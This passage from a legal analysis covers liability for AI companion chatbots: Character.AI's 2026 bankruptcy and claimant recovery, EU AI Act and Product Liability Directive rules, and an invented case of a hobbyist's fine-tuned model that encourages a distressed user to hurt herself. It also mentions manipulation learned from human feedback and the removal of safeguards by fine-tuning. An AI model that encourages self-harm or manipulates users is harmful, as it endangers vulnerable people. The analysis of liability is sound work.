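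States have also used older laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board acted against the company in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Users had created more than 18 million characters on the app by then, but Pennsylvania still pursued the company, so a marketplace shouldn't expect regulators to pursue its developers instead.

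### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. A bank had earlier approached about 28 potential buyers and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. According to Rijo's account of the investment banker's declaration, the potential buyers liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and regulators deterred them.

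The threat of liability had therefore cost the company a great deal before any court held it liable. That should make other platforms more careful, but it doesn't help the people already harmed, who now have to compete with other creditors.

The bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, probably including the one that the law firm Gibbs Mura says it filed on 13 August (*Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*). Claimants must instead submit claims in the bankruptcy case by a deadline. A district court, not the bankruptcy judge, must try any injury or death claim that the parties can't settle, and that may take years. State regulators can still seek orders about the company's conduct, but they must wait with other creditors to collect money.

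People with injury claims are normally unsecured creditors, so no particular asset guarantees their payment. They are paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose $40 million remains after those are paid and valid unsecured claims total $200 million. Each creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim receives $1 million. A family that settled in January is also an unsecured creditor for any part of the company's share that the company had not yet paid.

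Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, reports $59.4 million in cash. The cash may not cover everything owed, because the debt figure is a minimum and nobody knows what the disputed lawsuits are worth.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney's price for a licence to the technology and certain other assets is $20 million, including $7.5 million it paid before the bankruptcy. The court has scheduled a hearing on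 both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. If the judge agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2025 can generally claim against the money from the sale but not against the new owner. The new owner would be responsible for harm it causes. An app can therefore keep using the same models while responsibility for the harm they did earlier stays with the seller, which has little left except cash.

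Many people with possible claims may not know about the bankruptcy case. Character.ai says its 163 million users are not creditors, and it planned to inform them through a blog post and an in-app link instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). In one improvement, the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

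Claimants can still pursue defendants who aren't bankrupt. Bankruptcy's halt on lawsuits doesn't usually protect Google or the founders, and the Supreme Court held in Purdue Pharma (2024) that a bankruptcy plan can't release such defendants from claims without the claimants' consent. Conway's ruling on component makers became more useful to claimants once Character Technologies could no longer pay a large judgment, because Google still could.

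State attorneys general asked the court to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. As Jones explains, they cite cases in which the FTC made companies destroy both improperly obtained data and the models built with it. The company has agreed not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but that doesn't remove whatever its models learned from their conversations. An order to destroy data and models would hurt a marketplace badly, because its reward models depend on records of users' behaviour.

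### European law

The European Union's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", the person or company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. In a marketplace, the platform will usually be the provider of the chatbot. An outside developer who changes the base model enough may also become the provider of a general-purpose model.

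The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a fine-tuner as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Computing power for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a developer who retrains the whole model would need about 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. A hobbyist with 50 million tokens would use a hundred-thousandth of that, and almost no contest entrant will become a provider this way. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, because far less training is enough to remove a model's safeguards.

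The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay has little effect on companion chatbots, since they aren't on the high-risk list.

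A more important rule, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems whose manipulative techniques distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, this can include a system that learned to manipulate from human feedback, even if nobody intended it. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained could therefore be illegal in Europe. This would be difficult to prove, because a regulator would have to show that the technique impaired users' decisions and was likely to cause significant harm.

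Injured people will mostly rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Claimants have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

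Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This helps a user who can't see which model wrote a reply or how the platform chose it.

A company that builds someone else's software into its product is liable for defects in that software. If a hobbyist supplied the software free, as open source and outside any commercial activity, the directive exempts the hobbyist but not the company. A hobbyist who submits a model hoping to share $1 million in prize money may be engaged in commercial activity, but courts have yet to decide what counts.

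### A hobbyist's model wins

The following case is invented. A hobbyist in Ohio fine-tunes an open model on 50 million tokens of romantic fiction in which lovers never contradict each other. The model wins a contest scored on pairwise votes, which earns the hobbyist $1,000, and the platform makes the model its default. Early in 2027, a 30-year-old woman in California tells the chatbot character she is talking to that she wants to hurt herself. The model treats this as part of the story and encourages her. She injures herself badly and survives.

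She would probably sue the platform first. If it had no working crisis protocol and she can show that this failure caused her injury, she could claim under Senate Bill 243. She could also argue that the platform designed its product carelessly by promoting a model on votes alone, without testing how it responds to users in crisis. The platform might invoke Section 230, but it ran the model, chose it as the default and showed her the reply. Its better defence is that it didn't cause her injury, since she was thinking of hurting herself before the model replied.

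Her claim against the hobbyist depends on what the hobbyist knew. Training a model on romantic fiction is not obviously careless. But suppose the platform had sent the hobbyist three similar conversations during the contest, and the hobbyist kept the model unchanged because it was winning. The hobbyist would then have ignored a warning. Assembly Bill 316 would rule out the defense that the model acted by itself. She might win, but she would struggle to collect much from someone whose prize was $1,000.

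The base-model maker only published the weights and prohibited this use. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, that is probably too little involvement for a component claim. It would be different if the maker's engineers had helped the platform tune the model for companionship. A claim against the app store would be even weaker, unless the store had received complaints about the app and ignored them.

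Suppose she lives in Ireland and the platform put the model on the market after 9 December 2026. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness. She would argue that a companion app is defective if it encourages a distressed adult to injure herself, and she could ask the court to order the platform to produce its records. The platform would be liable for the hobbyist's model as part of its own product. The hobbyist might avoid liability under the exemption for free software, unless the prize made the work commercial.

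The result could change if the platform had mixed three models in the user's conversation. If the records show that the hobbyist's model wrote only the first few, harmless replies and another model wrote the harmful ones, the hobbyist has a good defence. The platform doesn't have that defence, because it served all three models. But if the platform has gone bankrupt by the time the user wins, she will be an unsecured creditor, and the hobbyist may be the only other person she can realistically sue.
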